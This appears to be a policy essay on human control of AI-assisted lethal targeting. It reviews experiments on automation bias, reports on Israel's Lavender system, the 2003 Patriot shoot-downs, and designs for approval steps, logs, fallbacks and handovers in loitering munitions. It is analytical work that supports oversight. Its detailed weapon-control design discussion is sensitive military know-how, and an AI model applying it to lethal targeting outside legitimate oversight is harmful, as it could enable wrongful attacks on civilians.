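In the largest recent experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested a replica of a real AI targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference, and the team found no evidence of automation bias. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security describes the added detail as three points of source data.

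This is good evidence that soldiers do not approve whatever a computer proposes. But the published summaries compare approval by the source of the advice and do not report how often participants caught errors. Participants who were generally suspicious of AI could have produced the same result by rejecting 30 per cent of its recommendations regardless of quality. The added detail may also have restored approvals for good and bad recommendations alike. Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations.

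Kahn and colleagues measured responses to wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right about half the time, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. On the easier images, which contained enough information to check the advice, wrong advice from the AI led cadets to switch to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, against 18.2 per cent for civilians.

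Those figures leave out people whose first answer was wrong and matched the AI's advice. Scores from the practice rounds allow a rough correction. They averaged 77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for civilians, where guessing would score 50 per cent. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as their practice answers, cadets gave the right final answer despite wrong advice about 69 per cent of the time (77 − 8), and civilians about 34 per cent (52 − 18). On this estimate, most of the gap comes from the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft, and a smaller part from their resistance to the AI.

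Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of all easier trials with AI advice. Since the advice was correct in only about half of those trials, this would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count apparently includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice, so it is weak evidence of distrust.

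*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which neither correct nor wrong AI-style labels had a significant effect on decisions about whether to shoot. In the experiment, 54 trainee officers acted as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 short clips and decided whether to shoot a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips carried a correct label, some a wrong one and some none. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for labels to matter, so they blurred the clips and tested another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still made no significant difference.

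With only 27 people in the blurred round, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. One harmless object was an oddly shaped camera, which the team chose because real operations involve objects that are new to both people and AI. In the clear clips, the team's model put the chance of a correct decision at 94 per cent when a person in uniform held a rifle and the label was wrong, but at 32 per cent when the person held the camera. If the same object confuses both the operator and the AI, the operator is not an independent check, and an approval step may not catch the error. The trainees also remained confident when they were wrong.

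Some judgements have no correct answer, so errors cannot be measured. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 30 cadets moved towards that option. The share was almost identical for the robot (20 of 41) and the human (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 moved again. A commander weighing proportionality might be just as open to the latest recommendation.

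These participants are closer to weapon operators than most experimental subjects are, but few are experienced operators. Only 4 of the 81 Australian trainees had been in combat. Fewer than half of the cadets invited at West Point took part, and those who did earned a small course credit. None of these experiments put anyone's life at risk. Real incidents, such as the Patriot missile system's attacks on allied aircraft in 2003, show that crews can accept a wrong identification in war, but not how often they do.

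### Why civilians deferred to random advice

The civilian figures in the West Point study come from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Its main finding was that over-reliance did not simply fall as people learned more about AI. The pattern resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. Because the study could not show whether soldiers would behave like the public, the cadets later did the same task.

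A simulation of drone strikes found far more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. They then showed one image again without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, 135 people in a university laboratory reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and 423 people online did so 67.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online.

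The two sets of participants differed, and so did their tasks. West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and the Australian trainees could see the object in the person's hand. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident at the start. People seem to resist wrong advice better when they can check it against their own evidence. For version A of the munition, a clear image is therefore more valuable than a strong warning not to trust the software.

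### Time, workload, training and displayed confidence

None of the military experiments isolates the effect of time pressure. Kahn and colleagues combined two time limits with different amounts of hidden detail and report no separate estimate of the time limits' effect. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked to decide and still deferred to the robot in most cases. Time pressure may make automation bias worse, but people can over-trust a machine even when they are not rushed.

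Workload is a larger concern when AI finds targets faster than people can. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human team identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system generates 50 a day. With the same number of reviewers, each target would get less than one-180th of the attention. The experiments described above did not test such a workload, since each participant made only a handful of decisions. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* examined tiredness in people searching for undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve detection when people were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

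The comparison between cadets and civilians is the main evidence on training, but attendance at West Point was not randomly assigned. Cadets had more experience with AI, more often studied science or engineering, and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences and still found less automation bias among cadets, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

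What cadets were told about an adviser's quality influenced them more than whether the adviser was human or AI. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Trusting a well-tested adviser more would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so relying on it did not help the cadets. A supplier's assurances could mislead operators in the same way.

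*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment with 131 students who managed simulated uncrewed vehicles. Showing them more of the reasoning behind the advice improved their decisions about when to follow it, but showing the system's confidence did not, even though a confidence score can warn an operator about a particular recommendation. A score of 0.93 on the munition's screen may therefore be of little help to an operator who has no other evidence.

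### When explanations increase acceptance

Explanations can lead people to accept more advice without making them better at spotting mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. On three datasets, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

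Later work has partly confirmed this. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports another simulation with uncrewed vehicles, in which about 190 people saw either a medium or a high level of detail behind the advice. Those who saw the high level accepted 94 per cent of the correct advice, compared with 88 per cent for the medium level, but they rejected no more of the wrong advice. At these rates, the extra detail would lead reviewers of the 1,000 recommendations above to approve 54 more sound targets but prevent no more wrongful attacks.

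A recommendation may discourage people from examining the evidence. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave participants extra information with or without a recommendation of which vehicle to choose. Participants seemed to scrutinise the information more closely when they received no recommendation, but the extra information improved their decisions only when they also received one.

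#### People and AI compared with either alone

In a meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined the results of experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, software that produces text or images. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second result comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself.

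The newer analysis agrees with an earlier finding based mostly on older kinds of AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) estimated the loss at 0.23 standard deviations across more than 100 studies. Combining people with AI improved performance when the people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. A weakness of the newer analysis is that AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples.

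*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, an experiment on matching photographs of faces, shows how such losses arise. The aid was right 95 per cent of the time, but people who used it did worse on average, and only 74 of roughly 160 matched or beat it. Eight people corrected both of its errors but also overturned two of its correct answers, so they scored the same as the aid alone.

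In the first calculation, the operator's review also lowers overall accuracy, even though it prevents 30 wrongful attacks. The software alone is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. With review, 855 correct approvals and 30 correct rejections make 885 right decisions. Averages like those in the meta-analyses generally give an attack on a civilian vehicle no more weight than a missed radar. A military that considers the attack worse should not abandon human approval because of those averages, but it should also not assume that adding a person improves every result.

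The 2026 meta-analysis also found that people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when the AI gave explanations. This is compatible with Bansal and colleagues' findings. If an AI is usually better than the person, anything that makes the person accept more of its advice will raise average performance, even if the person catches no more errors. The analysis of explanations was exploratory and cannot separate their effect from that of other features of the experiments. People recruited through online work platforms also gained less from AI than other participants, which is another reason not to apply these averages directly to soldiers.

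### Reports of very short reviews in Gaza

The best-known claims about human review in war concern Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to help identify suspected fighters as targets. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) repeats reports that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement that appears in a column on Today in the Markets, it described the system as a database that human analysts used to verify targets already identified, and said its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and collateral damage for each target. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Drawing on a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence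 commanders were willing to accept.

That explanation shifts responsibility, but it does not necessarily mean that the attacks were more accurate. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) quotes a former British officer with Israeli military contacts, who said that target officers were content with a probability of about 80 per cent. This is one person's account, and a threshold is not an error rate. But if commanders did set a low threshold, the resulting wrong attacks would be due to policy, and teaching operators to resist automation bias would not prevent them.

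An operator could also check every target carefully and still approve attacks that a stricter limit on civilian harm would have forbidden. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimonies, estimates that the Israeli military accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member, NZ Herald reports. A former legal adviser to the military said the ratio in 2014 had been one civilian for a high-level target. The military says its assessments comply with the law of war.

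The published accounts do not establish how long reviews usually took, whether the 20-second check was the only one, what the operators could see, or how many approved targets were wrong, so nobody can calculate what share of wrong recommendations the reviewers caught. A 20-second check may be enough if analysts have already spent hours on the target, but even a long check achieves little if the operator sees only the software's output. If the military kept full decision records, including what was on the screen, and let outsiders see them, those records would settle much of the dispute.

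The reports and *Black Box Warfare* do not refute each other. Soldiers who know that researchers are studying a few of their decisions may behave differently from soldiers with thousands of names to review during a war.

### Interface measures that may help

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. The evidence for particular measures in targeting is thin.

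#### Forced delay

Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before people receive the AI's advice, or giving the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance. That experiment was about planning healthy meals, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in combat. Since Holbrook's participants deferred to the AI despite having unlimited time, a delay probably helps only if the operator has something to examine. For version A, locking the approval button for ten seconds would be pointless if the video were too blurred to show people near the radar. The delay would also give a moving radar more time to travel.

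#### Independent assessment first

The operator could watch the video and describe the object before the software reveals its label. This would prevent the label from influencing the operator's first look and leave a record of any disagreement. Participants in both Kahn's and Holbrook's experiments gave their own answer first, but Holbrook's participants usually abandoned theirs when the robot disagreed. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much the order matters.

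A stricter version would forbid an attack unless the two assessments agree. If the operator's own identifications are right 77 per cent of the time, like those of the cadets in practice, and the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, 23 of the 100 wrong recommendations would pass, along with 693 of the 900 right ones. Only 3.2 per cent of approved attacks would be wrong, but the force would give up 207 sound targets. More than 23 wrong recommendations would pass if people and software make the same mistakes, as they may with the oddly shaped camera.

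The operator and the software could also do different jobs. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, although the analysis cannot prove that dividing the work was the reason. With version A, the software could identify the radar signal while the operator looked only for civilians nearby, which the operator could not do by relying on the score of 0.93.

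#### Seeded errors

A military could insert false recommendations among the real ones and measure how often operators reject them. Airport security similarly adds fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. None of the experiments described here tested this method on targeting decisions, but two findings support it indirectly. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In the vehicle simulation that compared medium and high detail, people who saw the high level of detail were also less likely to reject wrong advice when the system was more reliable. Regular false recommendations might keep operators expecting errors that the real system rarely makes.

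Tests with seeded errors would also give commanders a measured catch rate instead of an assumed one. If operators reject 30 of 100 seeded errors, the estimate is 30 per cent, plus or minus about 9 percentage points. Commanders also need to know how often operators reject correct recommendations, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every error. Such tests are safest in a simulator. On a live system, the software would have to block the attack whenever an operator approved a seeded target, and operators might start to assume that a real family beside a radar was another test.

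## What changes when no one approves each attack

An operator who catches only 30 of 100 wrong recommendations still prevents 30 wrongful attacks. A fully autonomous system has no such operator, so traceability, safe states and explanation serve different purposes there than in a human-in-the-loop system.

| Requirement | System | Purpose | Audience | Timing | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
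| Traceability | Human-in-the-loop | Show what the software proposed and what the operator saw and approved | Investigators; an operator facing blame | During the flight and at the moment of approval | The log contains the approval but not the display |
| Traceability | Fully autonomous | Show what the weapon did and what the commander had authorised | Investigators; the commander planning the next launch | Before launch, and until the link or the weapon is lost | The crucial data do not survive |
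| Safe state | Human-in-the-loop | Prevent an attack without a valid approval | The operator, who may be able to give new instructions | When nobody answers or the link fails | The weapon stops needlessly, or an enemy makes it stop |
| Safe state | Fully autonomous | Stop an attack that a person might have refused | The commander, who sets the conditions in advance | When the software detects a problem | The software detects no problem |
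| Explanation | Human-in-the-loop | Help the operator accept or reject one attack | The operator | Seconds before the attack | The operator believes a plausible but false reason |
| Explanation | Fully autonomous | Help the commander predict how the weapon will behave | The commander; later, investigators | Before launch and after the strike | The mission differs from the tests |

The largest difference is when an explanation can be used. Version A of the munition needs approval for each attack, so its operator can read an explanation and change what happens next. Version B needs no such approval, so an explanation can influence only the decision to launch it or a later mission.

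### The argument for relying on approval

Every weapon is built within limits on cost, weight and radio capacity, so a programme manager may ask whether a person's approval can replace some of the other safeguards. The argument is that operators supply judgement, so the software does not have to foresee everything. They can ask questions, so the system needs less explanation built in. They also answer for the result, so investigators know whom to question and need fewer records.

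For example, an operator who sees the family sheltering beside the radar can refuse the attack even though no rule mentions them. To do the same, version B would need a sensor that recognises people and a rule on how close they may be to the target. Approval also provides a simple fallback, because version A does not attack if nobody answers.

An operator could do all of these things. American missile crews had the chance to do them in 2003, and the inquiries that followed describe what happened in unusual detail.

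### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, which makes it a human-in-the-loop system. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised system. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

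#### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery began to track it. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which equipment on an allied aircraft should answer automatically. They received no reply, fired, and killed both men on board the Tornado. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

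The inquiry board found many contributing causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models worldwide, but the board thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. The battery could check encrypted IFF replies, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler type that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The Army had trained the battery's crew to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

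The published summary does not give the firing mode. It describes the crew launching the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode, whereas Hawley's account implies that the batteries were in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, described the operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic". The crew had a minute to either approve the shot in semi-automatic mode or stop it in automatic mode, and in both cases they would have had to decide from the same symbol and the same missing IFF reply.

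#### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April two batteries and a command centre mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. The second battery detected the aircraft seconds after the centre had labelled its track a missile. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, and the pilot, Nathan White, died. The article does not give the firing mode or say how long there was to decide.

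Hawley gives a different account, in which the officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only that the crews should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley attributes the original track to radar interference. He believes the interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the jet instead.

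A time-stamped record of the order, the mode and the state of each launcher would help settle which account is right. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of incidents like these, even though the batteries and their crews had survived.

#### Rare errors among many aircraft

Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, and the Defense Science Board judged the defence against those missiles a substantial success. The batteries also mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that period, so the mistakes amounted to about one in 20,500 sorties, but they made up 2 of the batteries' 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. Crews trained to trust the system were therefore relying on it in conditions where a very small rate of misidentification could account for a large share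 of their targets.

### What the crews' approval added

The Tornado case only partly supports the claim that a person can supply useful judgement. The crew could probably have saved the aircraft by waiting, which required no special skill in reading radar tracks. Their training discouraged waiting and had not taught them to recognise false alarms. The experiments on human review also partly support the claim, because people resisted wrong advice better when they had their own evidence to check it against.

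The crew did ask a question when they sent the IFF signal, but they could not tell whether the lack of a reply meant an enemy missile or an allied aircraft with a broken transponder. With a better link they could have asked headquarters, and the board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. An explanation might also have helped if it had shown that the track matched only a very broad description of a missile. Being able to ask questions therefore helps an operator only if the system, or somebody else, can answer them.

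The premise that the operator answers for the result is the weakest. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that the Central Command investigation found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and that the military charged and disciplined nobody. That seems fair to a crew who had followed their rules of engagement. But other people had written those rules, chosen the criteria and designed the training. Even knowing who had fired, the British board needed records to look beyond the crew. It had the aircraft's data recorder and wreckage, and witness statements from both countries.

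Responsibility can also move up the chain of command. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two returning Navy jets for anti-ship missiles and fired at both, destroying one, according to Task & Purpose. The Navy relieved the ship's commanding officer the following month, as Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports. A record naming only the person who fired would be of little help in judging whether the commanding officer was the right person to remove.

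Approval reduces the need for one safeguard. Version A holds its fire if the operator does not answer, so its software does not have to recognise every situation in which an attack would be wrong. But approval increases the need for explanations, because the operator has to judge each proposal. The log must also record what the display showed and how the operator responded.

#### Is approval without explanation only a button press?

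Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is widely considered unacceptable, and that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not really have control. They wrote the paper for government delegates at the UN talks. Moyes's organisation, Article 36, had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into that debate.

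Human approval can be valuable even if the system keeps no records and doesn't explain itself. The operator needs to understand the situation, but an explanation from the software is only one way to achieve that. For example, an operator watching clear video can see ambulances beside a radar and protect the people in them by refusing the attack.

Without records, a commander cannot tell whether an operator who approved 50 proposals in a row examined them or merely pressed the button. Roff and Moyes also argue that people act differently when they expect to be held accountable. That effect is weaker if nobody can reconstruct what the operator knew.

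Hawley reaches a similar view from experience. He observed that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the control station was enough to meet the requirement for human control. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. A log or an explanation would not fix this unless the crew was also better trained.

### Can logs and fallbacks replace the missing approval?

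A fully autonomous system needs another way to do what an approving operator would have done. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019), a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, identifies three functions that human control should serve: stopping malfunctions from harming civilians, making it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensuring that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. A fallback could perform part of the safety function, and a log could perform part of the accountability function.

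An automatic fallback check could prevent as many wrongful attacks as a mediocre operator. Suppose version B has a check that rejects 30 of every 100 wrong targets, the same share that the operator of version A catches. Each version would then attack the other 70. But a military could install the same check in version A. If the operator and the check make unrelated errors, version A would attack 49 of every 100 wrong targets (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If they miss the same targets, it would still attack 70, and the operator would prevent no additional wrongful attacks.

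An automatic check and a human operator will also catch different errors. The check can compare every proposal with a long list of known civilian radars without fatigue, but it will not detect a surrendering crew unless somebody has prepared it to recognise one. An operator may notice the crew but miss a small difference between two radar signals. The automatic check is therefore a better substitute for the operator where the possible mistakes are few and well understood.

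Roff and Moyes accept some substitution of this kind. They would let another system or process intervene in time when a system works faster than people can react. But they also want people to judge each attack, so the automatic intervention would support that judgement, not replace it.

A log can help a commander stop later attacks, but not the one it records. Suppose a commander plans to launch 20 munitions of version B, and the recogniser mistakes a common type of weather radar for a military one. If all 20 launch together, every one that meets such a radar may make the same mistake. If the commander launches four at a time and examines the transmitted records between groups, the error might affect only the first four. Deciding whether to launch each group partly replaces approving each attack. This safeguard depends on the records surviving, reviewers recognising the mistake, and the military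 having time to wait.

Even a careful review can lead to the wrong remedy. American commanders changed their procedures in the 11 days between the two Patriot incidents. If Hawley's account is correct, the new procedure contributed to the death in the second incident.

Stronger logs and fallbacks do not help meet the requirement that a person decide whether to kill. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the idea that good explanations could legitimise autonomous targeting in general. In their view, explanations are meant to improve an operator's control. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful attacks would not be persuaded by these objections, and no test result could settle the disagreement.

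### Changing the arrangement during a mission

With the Patriot launchers on standby, a person had to act before anything could fire, as the commanders intended, even though the system was formally in automatic mode. In Hawley's account, an order that did not mention firing removed that approval step. The officer either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

A munition that can operate as either version A or version B would carry the same risk. The command to remove the approval step should be separate from all others and have an unmistakable name, such as "attack without approval". The commander should give it, taking over the judgement that the operator would otherwise make about each target. Any operator should be able to restore the approval step at once, because restoring it by mistake usually leads only to a missed target. The exception is a weapon protecting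 people from an incoming missile, where a sudden need for approval could be fatal.

The change also needs a time limit and a defined area, so that the munition returns to version A if the commander does nothing. The log should record who ordered the change, why, when it expires, and when each operator's screen displayed the new mode. Without that last entry, investigators could not tell whether an operator knew that the munition would now attack unless the operator intervened.

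A lost link should not switch the weapon from version A to version B unless the commander has authorised this before launch. Otherwise an enemy could cause the switch by jamming the link.

#### Operators called in late

A person taking back control has to understand what is happening, not just press a switch. Hawley cites considerable evidence that people who have been out of active control take longer to notice problems and intervene. He quotes a general who asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley draws on 35 years of work with Patriot but gives no measured time for a handover.

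Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to notice and read an alert, 15 to find the target on the map, 20 to watch the video and 15 to decide. The total is 60 seconds, as long as the Tornado's attackers had. The munition can circle for that minute without firing, using one-fortieth of its fuel. In the earlier example of the ship's gun, the missile arrives in only 20 seconds. A sailor called in at that point would appear to have control but not have enough time to exercise it. The sailor would need to have followed the situation from the start.

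Where possible, the system should enter a safe state before a handover and stay there until the operator confirms taking control. To test handovers, testers could interrupt operators at random moments during other work and ask them for the weapon's mode, its location and what is near the target. They should compare the answers and response times with those of operators who monitored the system throughout. If operators know exactly when the alert will come, the test would make handover look easier than it is.

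Someone also needs clear authority to stop an attack. During the Gettysburg incident, the strike group's lawyer noticed the tracks of friendly aircraft on the display, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times reports that word of possible friendly fire spread over the next few minutes and nobody gave orders. The jets were already under fire by then, but in another case a warning could save lives if one person has the duty to act on it.

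### How much human control is enough?

#### Human judgement for every attack

Roff and Moyes want people to make a legal judgement about each attack. Under their proposal, a weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a person's order, and a general's approval of the campaign would not meet this requirement. They place the judgement at the tactical level, where a commander can know the particular target and its surroundings.

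This requirement does not necessarily mean approval for every shot, because a single attack can involve several uses of force against several objects. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that nobody has settled how far apart those uses of force may be in space or time. If a commander sends version B against three radars parked in one field, the launch might count as a decision about one attack. If "any mobile radar within 100 km²" could also be one attack, the requirement would exclude very little. Roff and Moyes warn against stretching the term "attack" in this way.

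The main practical objection to requiring human approval for each attack is that it can be too slow. After the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, which he considers lucky. Although he is one of the system's sharpest critics, he accepts a high level of automation against a large missile attack, because people approving each shot would be overwhelmed.

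#### Control that varies with the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to meet this objection with five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. They would require one of the two strictest levels by default. States could agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules about a weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works.

| Level | Who does what | When they might allow it |
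|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Against targets that people chose during planning, or where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | In defence of occupied sites or vehicles |
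| 5 | Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Never |

Version A is at level 3 because the operator can only accept or reject the radar that the software has selected. It also circles in search of targets and relies on a trained network, and Amoroso and Tamburrini treat both as reasons for stricter control. Over an inhabited area, their default would probably rule out version A as well as version B. A level 2 design would show several objects and leave the choice to the operator. The operator might then examine the evidence more closely, as people seemed to do in one experiment when they received information without a recommendation.

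They also require weapons to give operators understandable information and reasons, and consider weapons that cannot do so incompatible with proper human control. They acknowledge that many neural networks could not meet this requirement in 2019, and suggest that defences against sudden attacks may need special rules. Under their scheme, an operator therefore needs an explanation to approve an attack adequately, whereas the argument for relying on approval treats approval as a possible replacement for explanation.

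Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach suits the differences between weapons better than a single rule would, but it would be harder to negotiate and enforce. States would have to agree on each exception, and someone would have to judge during a war whether civilians are present. The absolute ban on level 5 also appears to cover CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that endangered no civilian objects. This is awkward because Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise stricter proposals on the grounds that they could outlaw weapons whose lawfulness nobody had disputed.

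#### Judgement before launch

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without setting a minimum for every attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the United States told the UN talks in 2018 that no fixed level suits every context. They agree with this but disagree with the American conclusion that a weapon may sometimes attack without further human involvement. The Dutch government has taken a related position that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the attack.

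Defenders such as Horowitz point out that ordinary guided missiles already travel beyond anyone's control, but a commander can still judge the target, the area and the weapon before launch. Jamming strengthens the argument, since an approval requirement is of little use to a force that cannot communicate with its weapons. The Tornado inquiry also offers some support. Most of the causes it identified arose before the final minute, in the software criteria, training, missing codes and planned air routes, so better decisions earlier could have prevented the attack.

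Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that judgement at the planning stage works for targets that people have already located, but much less well for targets a weapon finds by itself. They worry particularly about loitering weapons, because conditions on the ground may change after launch. One example is the clinic that opened too late to appear on version B's site list.

A commander can reduce this problem by limiting where and for how long the weapon searches. Suppose 50 unlisted places where civilians shelter are spread evenly across version B's 100 km² search area. If the commander confines the munition to 1 km² around a radar that scouts have just reported, the expected number of these shelters in the search area falls to 0.5. Cutting the search from 40 minutes to five also leaves less time for people to move in. Radars and civilians may both be near roads, so the real number could be higher,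 but the commander has a much smaller area to check.

This is the best case for judgement before launch, and it depends on the other requirements more than version A does. The commander needs test results that show which objects the software confuses, and a fallback that keeps the munition inside the smaller area. Directive 3000.09 leaves senior officials to decide whether such test results and fallbacks are good enough, and sets no limit on the number of wrongful attacks.

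## Whether the law of war requires records and explanations

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US defence department, which can rewrite it. A duty under the law of war would apply much more widely, but no general treaty on the conduct of war mentions AI logs or explanations. The closest parallel is in the amended mine protocol, which contains the self-destruction limits described earlier and also requires armies to record where they lay mines. Anyone who argues that the law requires records for autonomous weapons has to derive that duty from older, more general duties.

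Many of these general duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting war victims. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice.

### Four existing duties

#### Reviewing a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer must therefore know what the weapon will do in normal or expected use. For the example munition, this includes knowing which objects the software mistakes for air-defence radars, how often and in what conditions.

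Test results can supply most of this for the conditions that testers tried, but they do not show where the results stop applying. In the earlier example, the network relied on a lorry parked beside a mast. If no civilian radar in the tests had a lorry next to it, the munition could pass despite this weakness, which a faithful explanation might reveal.

The ICRC says reviewers need to understand, predict and explain how a weapon operates well enough to assess the duties that apply after an attack as well as before it. On that reading, a reviewer could object to a munition because nobody could investigate its strikes.

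A state must also repeat the review if a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. If version 13 of the recogniser replaces version 12, the state has to know which one the reviewers approved, so the duty implies keeping at least some development records. Software that continues to learn after launch could change when nobody can review it. Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually have to trust that they were thorough.

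#### Taking precautions

The duty of precautions requires a commander, where feasible, to verify a target and choose a suitable weapon. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. To meet this duty, a commander has to know the weapon's weaknesses and what is in the area that day. Tests help only with the weaknesses, since a commander cannot learn from even 300 faultless trials whether, for example, a clinic opened in the area last week.

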